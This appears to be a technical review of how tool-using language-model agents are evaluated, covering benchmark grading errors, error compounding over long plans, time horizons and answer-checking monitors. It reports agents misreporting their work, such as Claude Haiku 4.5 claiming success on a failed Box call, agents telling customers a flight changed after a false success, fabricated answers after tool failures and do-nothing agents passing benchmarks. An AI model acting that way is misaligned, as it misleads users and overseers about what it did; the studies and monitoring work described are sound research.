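The method has a weakness when the correct outcome is to change nothing, as when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. Designers can prevent this. In the *MultiVerse* test (2026), an agent that makes no tool calls passes none of 397 tasks.

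Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, look for unwanted changes as well as the intended one. They copy the full state of simulated versions of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar before and after each run, and list every record that the agent added, deleted or changed. A run passes only if

$$\mathrm{Pass} = \mathrm{clean} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{every required change is present}]$$

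equals 1. Here $\mathrm{clean}$ is 0 if the list contains any change that the task doesn't explain. In the shop, an agent that correctly refunded one order but also deleted another would fail.

In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect files in a Box "hub". Box introduced an API for managing hubs in July 2025, but the model, working without documentation, tried the API for a different feature. It got empty responses and reported success anyway. The list of changes showed that the hub didn't exist.

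A state check covers only what the agent changed. If the accountant had asked for the revenue in the chat instead of by email, the database would look the same whether the planner answered €2,250 or €2,610. Test designers therefore often add a check on the reply's text, which can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the test failed it because the answer didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, the test passed an agent that handed the customer over to a human without calling the return tool.

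Experts who reviewed 496 runs from four widely used tests disagreed with the official verdict in 92. They disagreed on 9.8% of runs for τ²-Bench and 30.5% for LiveMCPBench, which relies on a model judge. When Vaghasiya and colleagues repeated the LiveMCPBench test 23 times with the same model, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that variation comes from the agent and some from the judge, which writes new grading criteria each time. The paper also presents a competing benchmark, so the team has an interest in finding faults, but the examples are specific enough to check.

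### Recovery from a faulty step

Rather than substituting an argument in the first call, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested recovery in *More Vulnerable than You Think* by cutting successful traces off partway through, adding one faulty step and having a model continue. The traces came from ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use real web services. Each faulty step called an irrelevant tool, left out the arguments, misnamed an argument or gave an argument a wrong value. The step also included whatever the tool returned.

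The table shows the change in the share of completed tasks, in percentage points, for seven of the nine models:

| Model | Wrong tool | Missing arguments | Wrong argument name | Wrong argument value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | -1.9 | -2.2 | -3.4 | -2.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | -2.4 | -3.6 | -6.2 | -3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | -0.1 | -0.2 | -2.2 | -13.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -14.4 | -11.7 | -15.4 | -13.0 |
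| Llama-3.1-70B | -8.9 | -9.2 | -6.5 | -10.6 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | -7.5 | -13.0 | -17.0 | -23.3 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | -4.6 | -10.8 | -12.0 | -20.3 |

Wrong argument values were the most harmful error for five of the six open-weight models. Increasing model size reduced the harm from some errors but barely reduced it for this one. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the loss from missing arguments shrank from 5.3 points to 0.2, while the loss from wrong values only fell from 13.6 to 13.0.

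Xiong and colleagues attribute this to reasoning, which they think improves less with model size than the ability to follow a format. A simpler explanation is that a missing or misnamed argument usually produces an error message, which a larger model can use, while a wrong value often produces a normal result. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The losses are much smaller than in the paired experiment. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 3.7 points after a wrong value here, but its errors rose by 36.0 points under Gurram's validator. There are several possible reasons:

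- The wrong value stayed visible in the trace, so the model could find it by rereading the call. In the paired experiment, the planner had written the right value.
- Every trace began with correct steps from a successful run, often by a different model, which may have given the model a good start.
- GPT-4o judged whether the task was complete, and a model judge may miss a wrong value in a plausible answer.

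Agents often fail to recover even when the tool reports an error. On scientific tasks in *SciAgentGym* (2026), the median model responded to only 32.9% of error signals, and the rate for correcting a faulty argument was 6.6%. The agent's response to an error seems to matter. In the office tasks of Pysklo and colleagues, looking up the correct value was associated with higher scores and repeating the same call was associated with failure, each in eight of nine models. These correlations rely on another model's labels and may partly reflect which tasks were easy.

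### Whether the planner could have known

A planner can correct an error only if it sees something that contradicts the error. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks from τ-bench with newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. It altered tool results instead of arguments, and it included a task only if the model had already solved it without the alteration. A model therefore could not appear robust just because it never ran tools.

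In one fault, the agent tried to change a flight reservation and the tool returned "success", but the reservation stayed the same. The agent relied on the false success in 101 of 141 runs, for instance by telling the customer that the flight had changed. It had already seen the unchanged reservation in only 17 of those 101 runs. It saw the reservation afterwards in 27 and never saw it in 57. So in most of these failures the agent acted without first checking the reservation, and it ignored evidence in only a few.

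The models differed greatly in whether they checked the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna reread it in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false success in one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged reservation in its 30 runs and relied on the false success every time. When He and colleagues removed an interface cue to reread the reservation, four of the models went from relying on the false success in 76 of 115 runs to doing so in all 115.

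An agent can see the evidence and still not use it. In a second fault, the harness moved a return flight's date to before the outbound flight. The same result contained both dates, yet the agents used the impossible date in all 149 runs.

A later correction does not undo the damage either. In 27 runs, the agent relied on the false success before it saw that the reservation was unchanged. By the end of 26 of those runs, it no longer claimed that the change had worked, but the customer might already have acted on the first message. He and colleagues therefore recommend measuring separately whether an agent avoids an error, whether it later withdraws the claim, and whether it repairs the consequences.

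An automatic judge that reads the trace also depends on contrary evidence appearing there. An adapted version of AgentRx, a tool that uses a language model to diagnose failed runs, detected 93% of the cases in which an agent relied on a fault after such evidence had appeared. It detected 9% when no such evidence had appeared.

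## Why success falls as plans get longer

A planner that gets 99 of every 100 calls right has about a 96% chance of getting all four calls in the March task right. If the shop asks for a separate report on each month of the year, the plan grows to 48 calls, and the chance of an error-free run drops to 62%.

This calculation assumes that every step has the same chance $p$ of being right, which is the planner's *step accuracy*, and that an error at one step doesn't make errors at other steps more likely. It also assumes that the planner never repairs a mistake, so a single error ruins the run. Two correct steps then have a probability of $p \times p$, and $t$ correct steps have a probability of

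$$P_t = p^t$$

The *horizon length* is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a set level, usually one half. Setting $p^t = 0.5$ and taking logarithms gives $t \ln p = \ln 0.5$, so

$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% | Steps until success falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 | 2 |
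| 99% | 37% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

When the success rate per step, $p$, is close to 1, the 50% horizon (the number of steps at which a plan's chance of success falls to half) is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that single-step tests understate progress. Improving from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-call score but makes the horizon ten times longer.

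The formula counts a plan as successful only if every step is correct. An error in the April report may not affect the May report, so a planner with 99% step accuracy would get 11.5 of the 12 reports right on average, even though it would get all 12 right only 62% of the time. Errors do the most damage in long plans when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

### A plan with 196 dependent calls

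In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, compute an MD5 hash through 196 tool calls in order. An MD5 hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of a text. The tools did the arithmetic exactly, but the model had to copy numbers of up to ten digits from the results into later calls. A single wrong digit changes the whole fingerprint, so the model can't reach the right answer by luck.

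At 99% step accuracy, the formula predicts success in 14% of runs. The model succeeded in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, or 62%, which implies a step accuracy of about 99.75%. Another 71 sessions ended without an answer, some of them because Pai and Xian aborted them during development. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the success rate to 21 of 105 and the implied step accuracy to about 99.2%, which triples the estimated error rate.

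The errors also weren't spread evenly across the run. Nearly half of the unfinished runs stopped within the first 24 calls. Seven of the longer runs skipped the same eight rounds of the computation, 40 to 47, and none of the successful runs did. A constant accuracy per step would not produce either pattern.

The model could complete the computation when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning in context at every turn. Without that reasoning, success fell sharply, and moving the same text into the model's visible messages didn't help. On a second hosting service, the same model produced only two answers, both wrong.

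### Errors that lead to more errors

To see how step accuracy changes during a run, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that consists almost entirely of carrying out steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between -99 and 99 to each word in a set of five-letter words. At each turn the user supplies a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and write the new total. The model doesn't need a plan or outside knowledge, because the user supplies every step and the dictionary is in the prompt.

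Suppose `drive` is 14, `alone` is -6 and `adult` is 5. The correct totals are 14, 8 and 13. A model that writes 14, 9 and 14 has made one mistake, at the second turn. The third turn counts as a correct step, since the model added 5 to its previous total, but the run as a whole has failed.

Sinha and colleagues ran this task on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the share of error-free runs fell below 50% within 15 turns even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. If step accuracy were constant, it would have to be as low as 95.5% for the share to fall to 50% at turn 15. The models' accuracy on individual turns actually declined as the run went on.

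That decline could happen because the context gets longer or because the model's own mistakes accumulate in it, and in an ordinary run both happen together. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell further, even though the context length stayed the same. They call this effect *self-conditioning*.

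The larger models Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they got worse as the history contained more errors. A plausible reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in a likely way, and after many wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or earlier turns may influence the model less because the harness removes its earlier reasoning and the new reasoning doesn't refer back to earlier answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

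Later work suggests that thinking doesn't generally remove the influence of earlier errors. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts at a problem into the context of 11 open-weight and proprietary models. Performance on eight reasoning tasks fell by 10% to 20%, and the new attempts repeated the structure of the old errors. Neither telling the model that the earlier attempt was wrong nor a successful check by the model itself eliminated the effect. The two findings are compatible because a model can add the next number to a total without rethinking the previous additions, whereas a failed attempt at the same problem gives it a line of reasoning to follow.

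Two other studies look more closely at what the context does:

- *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) altered facts in the earlier part of models' own long answers. Wrong facts made later facts less accurate, and so did length by itself. The accuracy of the whole earlier answer had roughly twice the effect of the accuracy of its last ten facts, so the harm isn't limited to recent mistakes.
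- *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) gave Qwen3 models a counter that goes up by one at every step. They kept this simpler count where the running sum had failed. Adding blocks of text to the context hurt the counter far more than it hurt the processing of the current step, which suggests that carrying a value forward is the more fragile part.

Sinha and colleagues tried several remedies. Asking the model to recheck its total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks filled its context, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked better. This approach suits the task because the next total depends only on the last one, but a planner may need an instruction or an identifier from much earlier.

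It is unclear how much self-conditioning contributes to real agent failures. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, but an agent may also repeat a failed search because it has not found an alternative.

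Their 2025 ranking of models is now mainly of historical interest. They measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies a step accuracy of about 99.99%. DeepSeek-V3, answering without thinking first, managed no more than six.

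### How long a task current models can finish

Steps as different as an addition and a tool call are hard to compare, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, which developed the measure, applies it mainly to software tasks.

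METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In early 2025 the doubling time was seven months. The figures below for the two Claude Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

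| Model | Reported | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About one working week |

The growth in task length is much better established than the exact lengths. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the available tasks were still hard enough to test the model. In January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR (2026) took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The November update added longer tasks.

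*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, included the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people timed were systematically faster or slower than typical. Counting those people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

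The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks got barely harder for models as human time rose from 2 to 30 minutes, but steadily harder beyond that. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

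A model with a horizon of a working week still fails half of the tasks of that length, so the horizon doesn't show that a planner could run the shop's reports unattended for a week. In software, the model can also check its work by running the code, whereas the shop's planner has no test for whether €2,250 is the right revenue.

### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

The accountant would want a success rate closer to 99% than to 50%, and estimating a 99% horizon from a 50% horizon requires an assumption about how the risk of failure changes with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. In each minute of human time, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. If $T_{50}$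 is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/T_{50}}$$

If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. The task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time should then be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this predicts 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise. People did not follow the rule as well. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant risk predicts 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

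Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter $k$ for how the risk changes:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale. As the task goes on, the risk stays constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k < 1$, and rises if $k > 1$. Hamilton found values of $k$ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the assumption of a constant half-life.

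METR itself uses a third curve. METR (2026) gives the horizon at success rate $p$ as

$$T_p = T_{50}\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls. The table applies the three curves to an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. It uses $\beta = 1$, which roughly matches the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
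|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 20% |
| METR's curve, $\beta = 1$ | 2.5 hours | 6.1 minutes | 20% |

METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well. In Hamilton's comparison, each fit better for seven models. The curves agree near the middle and diverge at high success rates, where there is little data, so Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". For anyone who needs a reliable planner, this uncertainty matters more than the exact 50% horizon.

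### Why success curves cannot settle the question

A success curve covers different tasks, so its shape depends partly on how they differ. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The risk of failure within each task is constant. Across all tasks, 28% of runs fail in the first hour, but between four and eight hours only about 8% of the surviving runs fail each hour. The risk appears to fall because most runs of the hard tasks have already failed.

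Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if $\beta$ is less than 1 in METR's curve, the same curve can arise from a risk that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. The same is true of a Weibull fit with $k$ below 1. Measuring such a curve more precisely therefore can't show that the risk falls during a task.

Running each task several times shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. They differ a great deal if a model solves some every time and others never. Zhao used METR's repeated runs in this way and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For five leading models in the older of two data sets, the results suggested that the risk rises during at least part of the task.

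This analysis itself assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao tested that assumption with chains of small calculations. The model receives a starting number and two lists, and at each step it multiplies the current number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. For example, if the starting number is 3 and the entries are 2 and 1, the result is 7. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version, and the first 24 steps were identical.

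Qwen3-8B, with reasoning enabled, attempted a short and a long version of 100 chains, eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the short version and 573 of 800 runs (72%) of the long version. It did worse on the long version for 65 chains and better for 17. Three further experiments with new chains gave the same result. In one of them, gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the shared steps when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48.

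Longer lists caused most of the loss in Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, success fell by 9.5 points in total. Lengthening the lists while still asking for only 24 results lowered it by 11.5 points, and asking for all 48 lowered it by another 1.3, which could be chance. These two losses add up to more than the total because an added instruction to stop after 24 results seems to have helped slightly. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far fewer than the amounts usually associated with long-context problems. In gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the loss, and asking for more results also clearly lowered success.

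Reasoning did not protect these models from the effect of length, even though it had protected Qwen3 from self-conditioning in the running-sum task. Step accuracy depends on the whole task, because the same step can be harder in a longer one. A developer who measures a planner's accuracy in four-call plans therefore can't safely use that figure in the formula for a 48-call plan.

The experiment covers two small open models and one kind of arithmetic, with no tools, so it doesn't show how large this effect is for tool use. But when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate number, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. This supports dividing long plans into shorter tasks, if something can verify the intermediate results.

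### Where long runs break

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, studied longer tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 variants on over 700 tasks. They lengthened operating-system and database tasks by adding steps, such as a permission check or another filter. For websites and robots, they combined several tasks into one.

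Success stayed fairly stable over the first extensions and then dropped sharply, except on robot tasks, where it declined steeply from the start. The drop came after very few extensions on website tasks and later on operating-system and database tasks. These drop points are hard to compare, because one extension adds a whole task on a website but only one or two checks in an operating system.

A constant step accuracy does not easily explain the sharp drop, because $p^t$ falls fastest at the beginning and then levels off. The error rate may have risen with length, as it did in the running-sum experiment, or the later extensions may have added more steps than the earlier ones.

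Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent continues as if it had worked |
| Instruction | Asked for "churned users", the agent applies its own definition instead of the company's |
| Planning | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer has finished |
| Accumulated errors | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis uses it |
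| False assumption | The agent assumes that every table has a `created_at` column |
| Forgetting | Told never to touch the payment data, the agent later proposes a change to it |
| Memory limit | The history outgrows the context, and the agent loses earlier notes on who owns which files |

The "forgetting" category covers instructions that are still in the context but that the agent no longer follows. The "memory limit" category covers information that has left the context, so a larger context window would address only memory limit failures.

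The first four categories made up 72.5% of the failures and the last three 27.5%. A language model assigned the labels, and it agreed well with a human expert on 40 failed runs ($\kappa = 0.84$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two human experts agreed less well with each other ($\kappa = 0.61$), and one run can fit several categories, so the split should be treated as approximate.

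Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory problems are the main problems in long tasks, and that better models alone probably won't solve them. Their examples make the first claim plausible, since a bad early plan affects every later step. Their evidence for the second is weaker, because the success curves come from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and the time horizons METR measures have grown many times over since those models came out.

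### False values and visible errors

If the planner adds up the shop's revenue for 2026 but requests April 2025 instead of April 2026, the wrong figure stays in the context, and the yearly total is wrong even if every other step is right. If the tool had returned an error instead, the planner could have corrected the date before any other step used the figure.

This problem differs from self-conditioning, in which an earlier error makes new errors more likely, because here a single error is enough to make the result wrong. Pai and Xian saw the same thing in their failed runs. Once the model had miscopied a number, the tools calculated exactly with the wrong input, and the error spread through the rest of the computation. Enabling thinking might prevent additional mistakes, but it wouldn't by itself correct the April figure.

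A small change to the compounding formula shows why visible errors do less damage. Let $e$ be the chance of an error at each step, $v$ the share of errors that produce a visible sign, and $r$ the share of visible errors that the planner repairs. The chance that a step leaves no lasting error is then

$$p_{\text{eff}} = 1 - e(1 - vr)$$

With an error rate of 1% and no visible errors, the horizon is 69 steps, as before. If every error is visible and the planner repairs 80% of them, the horizon rises to 346 steps. The 80% is an illustration and probably generous. The median model in *SciAgentGym* responded to only a third of error signals. If it had repaired the error every time it responded, the horizon would be only 103 steps.

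A repaired error can also lead to new ones, because the failed call usually remains in the context, and Cheng and colleagues found that failed attempts make similar errors more likely. Removing old calls would reduce this risk, but it can permanently hide a false value. In the April example, the call with the wrong year is the only evidence of the mistake, so the planner would have no sign that the figure is wrong if the harness deleted that call but kept the figure.

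Asking the planner to review its own work isn't a dependable substitute for such evidence. Chen and colleagues conclude from their research survey that self-correction doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning without information from outside the model.

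## Checking answers against what the tools returned

The tool results in the trace of the March task come from outside the model, so a developer can use them to check the planner's answer before it reaches the accountant. How much a check catches depends on what it compares. In the simplest check, the model states whether its tool returned anything usable. Other checks compare the figures in the answer with the tool results, confirm that a call ran, or trace a call's arguments back to the user's request.

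### Giving the model a way to report failure

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and colleagues required Gemini 2.5 Flash to start each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval had worked. If `query_orders` timed out, the planner's answer would look like this:

```text
retrieval_status: FAILED
The order database timed out, so I can't give the March revenue.
```

They compared this line with two general instructions to verify the tool's output. They tested every prompt on the same 688 requests, and the last two columns of the table compare each prompt with the unchanged one.

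| Change to the deployment prompt | Dishonest responses | Responses that became honest | Responses that became dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.10% | n/a | n/a |
| Status line added | 0.87% | 92 | 1 |
| Instruction to rely on the tool replaced by one to verify its output | 4.51% | 73 | 7 |
| Instruction to verify added, nothing removed | 6.54% | 67 | 15 |

All three changes make the model check the result, but only the status line gives it something to write when the check fails. The other two still require an answer. Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to this, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect. The status-line prompt also lists what counts as a failure, including redacted values and unreadable text, and the list closely matches the faults in the test. It also makes the model commit to a verdict before it writes the answer.

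Every tool call in this test failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have got a perfect score. The results therefore don't show how often the line would make a model reject good data.

The line helped less when Sethi and colleagues added it to the prompts of three existing agent frameworks. The dishonest rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI (measured on half of the fictional systems), from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex, and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents. One reason may be that models sometimes left the line out of their responses, and 46% to 49% of the responses without it contained a fabrication.

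A harness can search for the line and hold back any answer that lacks it or reports a failure. When the model wrote "FAILED", the rest of the response was honest in at least 99.7% of cases, although a few responses gave a false reason for the failure.

None of this helps if the planner wrongly believes it has all the data it needs. If `query_orders` returns two of the three orders with a success status, the planner would probably write "OK" despite the missing order. The honesty prompt that Kaynar and colleagues tested has the same limit. It cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall and from 15% to 6% after permission errors, but didn't reduce it when tools returned partial data.

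### Comparing the answer with the tool results

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that checks the agent's answer. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents it supervised. After the first tool error in a run, the monitor reviews every later step and can send the agent advice up to five times, such as to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor runs a series of checks, most of them in ordinary code.

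An early version only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. The model had no way to verify the facts it was judging, so the 118 answers it rejected included 39 correct ones along with 46 wrong ones.

Suppose the first `query_orders` call in the March task timed out, which activated the monitor, and the planner has now submitted an answer. The final checks would work like this:

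| Check | How it works | An answer it should reject |
|---|---|---|
| Match values | Code looks for the answer's main figures in the tool results | "Revenue was €2,520", a figure that no tool returned |
| Ask for a restatement | If the answer contains no figure to check, the agent has to state its result | "The report is finished" |
| Recompute totals | Code adds up, averages or counts the retrieved rows | "Orders came to $2,400", when the rows add up to $2,500 |
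| Look for a changed question | A language model compares the answer with the task | "February revenue was $1,900", after the planner gave up on March |

The recomputation runs before the matching check can reject an answer. Otherwise, if the planner added up the orders itself instead of calling `add_numbers`, the check would reject its correct total of $2,500 because no tool result contains that figure. The agent can also revise a rejected answer once, so it can still return a correct answer after a mistaken rejection.

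The code checks are narrow. The matching check rejects an answer only if none of its main figures appears in the tool results, so an answer with one real figure can pass even if another is invented. The recomputation covers only sums, averages and counts. In the reported runs it misread tasks whose answer is derived from a total, such as a converted amount, and rejected some correct answers. The correct answer to the March task, €2,250, is a converted amount, so the monitor might compare it with $2,500 and send the answer back.

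Despite these faults, the agents did better with the monitor:

| Runs with a fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, partial data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 38.3% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% | 32.1% |
| Monitor without the changed-question check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% | 40.7% |

The two Llama agents gained most. Llama-3.1-8B went from 19% to 39% correct, and Llama-3.1-70B went from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

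The monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps. Most of these calls were for supervising the steps, since the final checks need at most one call. Both versions of the monitor appear to have kept this supervision, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking answers and how much came from a stronger model's advice. The weakest agents gained the most, which suggests that the advice mattered.

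Partial data remained the main weakness. The monitor starts only after an error, and a shortened result doesn't produce one, so the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. Starting earlier would not have been enough, because an answer based on partial data can still match the tool results. If the database returns only the orders for $1,200 and $800, the tools will calculate $2,000 and €1,800. Both figures appear in the tool results, and the total is right for the rows the planner received. To find the missing order, a checker needs other evidence, such as a separate count of the month's orders.

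### Fewer wrong answers, or just fewer answers

A monitor can also reduce wrong answers by making the agent decline more often. Gurram tested one that uses no language model and takes about seven microseconds per trace. It withholds the answer after a second failed call, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result.

On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the share of wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8%, which looks like a large improvement. But the monitor declined 33.5% of the tasks, and declining removes some wrong answers even if the choice is random. If $w$ is the share of wrong answers without a monitor and $a$ the share of tasks declined, random abstention leaves

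$$w(1 - a) = 0.558 \times (1 - 0.335) = 0.371$$

Withholding the answers to a randomly chosen third of the tasks would have lowered the share to 37.1%, so only about 4 points of the monitor's 23-point reduction came from its choice of which answers to withhold.

These figures are based on text matching to identify wrong answers. When Gurram rescored the runs with the validator, even the 4 points disappeared. The validator could check 475 of the tasks, and the monitor had declined 186 of these. Without the monitor, the model got 100 of those 186 wrong, whereas it would have got about 130 wrong in a random selection of the same size. With the monitor, the number of correct answers fell from 144 to 41. Some of this may be chance, because two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagree on about 15% of tasks, but there is no evidence here that the monitor could recognise a wrong answer.

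The number check did particularly badly. Only 24% of the answers it withheld were wrong by the text-matching labels, partly because it mistook list numbering and parts of dates for invented figures. The rule about failed calls was right 85% of the time, but it depended on the malformed calls that Gurram's harness caused by hiding the argument schemas. When the schemas were visible, the rule applied to only 2.7% of traces.

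The monitor also missed the errors in Gurram's paired experiment. The rule about failed calls applied to 3.2% of the runs with a wrong argument and 3.5% of the same tasks without one, because a call with a wrong argument can still run without an error, as when it requests Manchester's weather instead of London's.

Kaynar and colleagues' monitor sends answers back for revision. With it, the share of correct answers rose and honest failures fell, so the improvement can't have come from declining more often. The status line is harder to judge, because declining is always right in a test where every tool fails.

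### Signed receipts

All of these checks assume that the trace is genuine. If a model can write text that passes for a tool result, a checker may accept an invention as evidence. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes that the harness sign a receipt for every call it runs. For the March orders, the receipt could look like this:

```json
{"id": "r-01", "tool_name": "query_orders",
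 "input_hash": "9f2c...", "output_hash": "41ab...",
 "result_count": 3, "facts": {"usd": [1200, 800, 500]},
 "timestamp_ms": 1775034000000, "duration_ms": 150,
 "signature": "c07e..."}
```

The two hashes are fingerprints of the call's arguments and of the tool's output. The signature is

$$\mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{id} \mid \text{tool name} \mid \text{input hash} \mid \text{output hash} \mid \text{time})$$

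where $K$ is a secret key and HMAC is a standard function whose result nobody can compute without the key. The harness holds the key and the model never sees it, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't run. Basu writes that changing the result count would also invalidate the signature, but the published formula leaves out both the count and the extracted facts. A careful checker would recompute them from the stored output, whose fingerprint the signature does cover.

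A valid receipt proves that the harness ran this tool with these arguments at this time and got this output. It proves nothing about whether the output was complete or whether the planner understood it:

| Error in the March task | What the receipts show |
|---|---|
| The planner claims to have emailed the accountant but never called `send_email` | No receipt for `send_email` |
| It reports €2,520 | A valid receipt whose output is 2,250, so a checker can find the mismatch |
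| It asks for March 2025 | A valid receipt for the wrong year |
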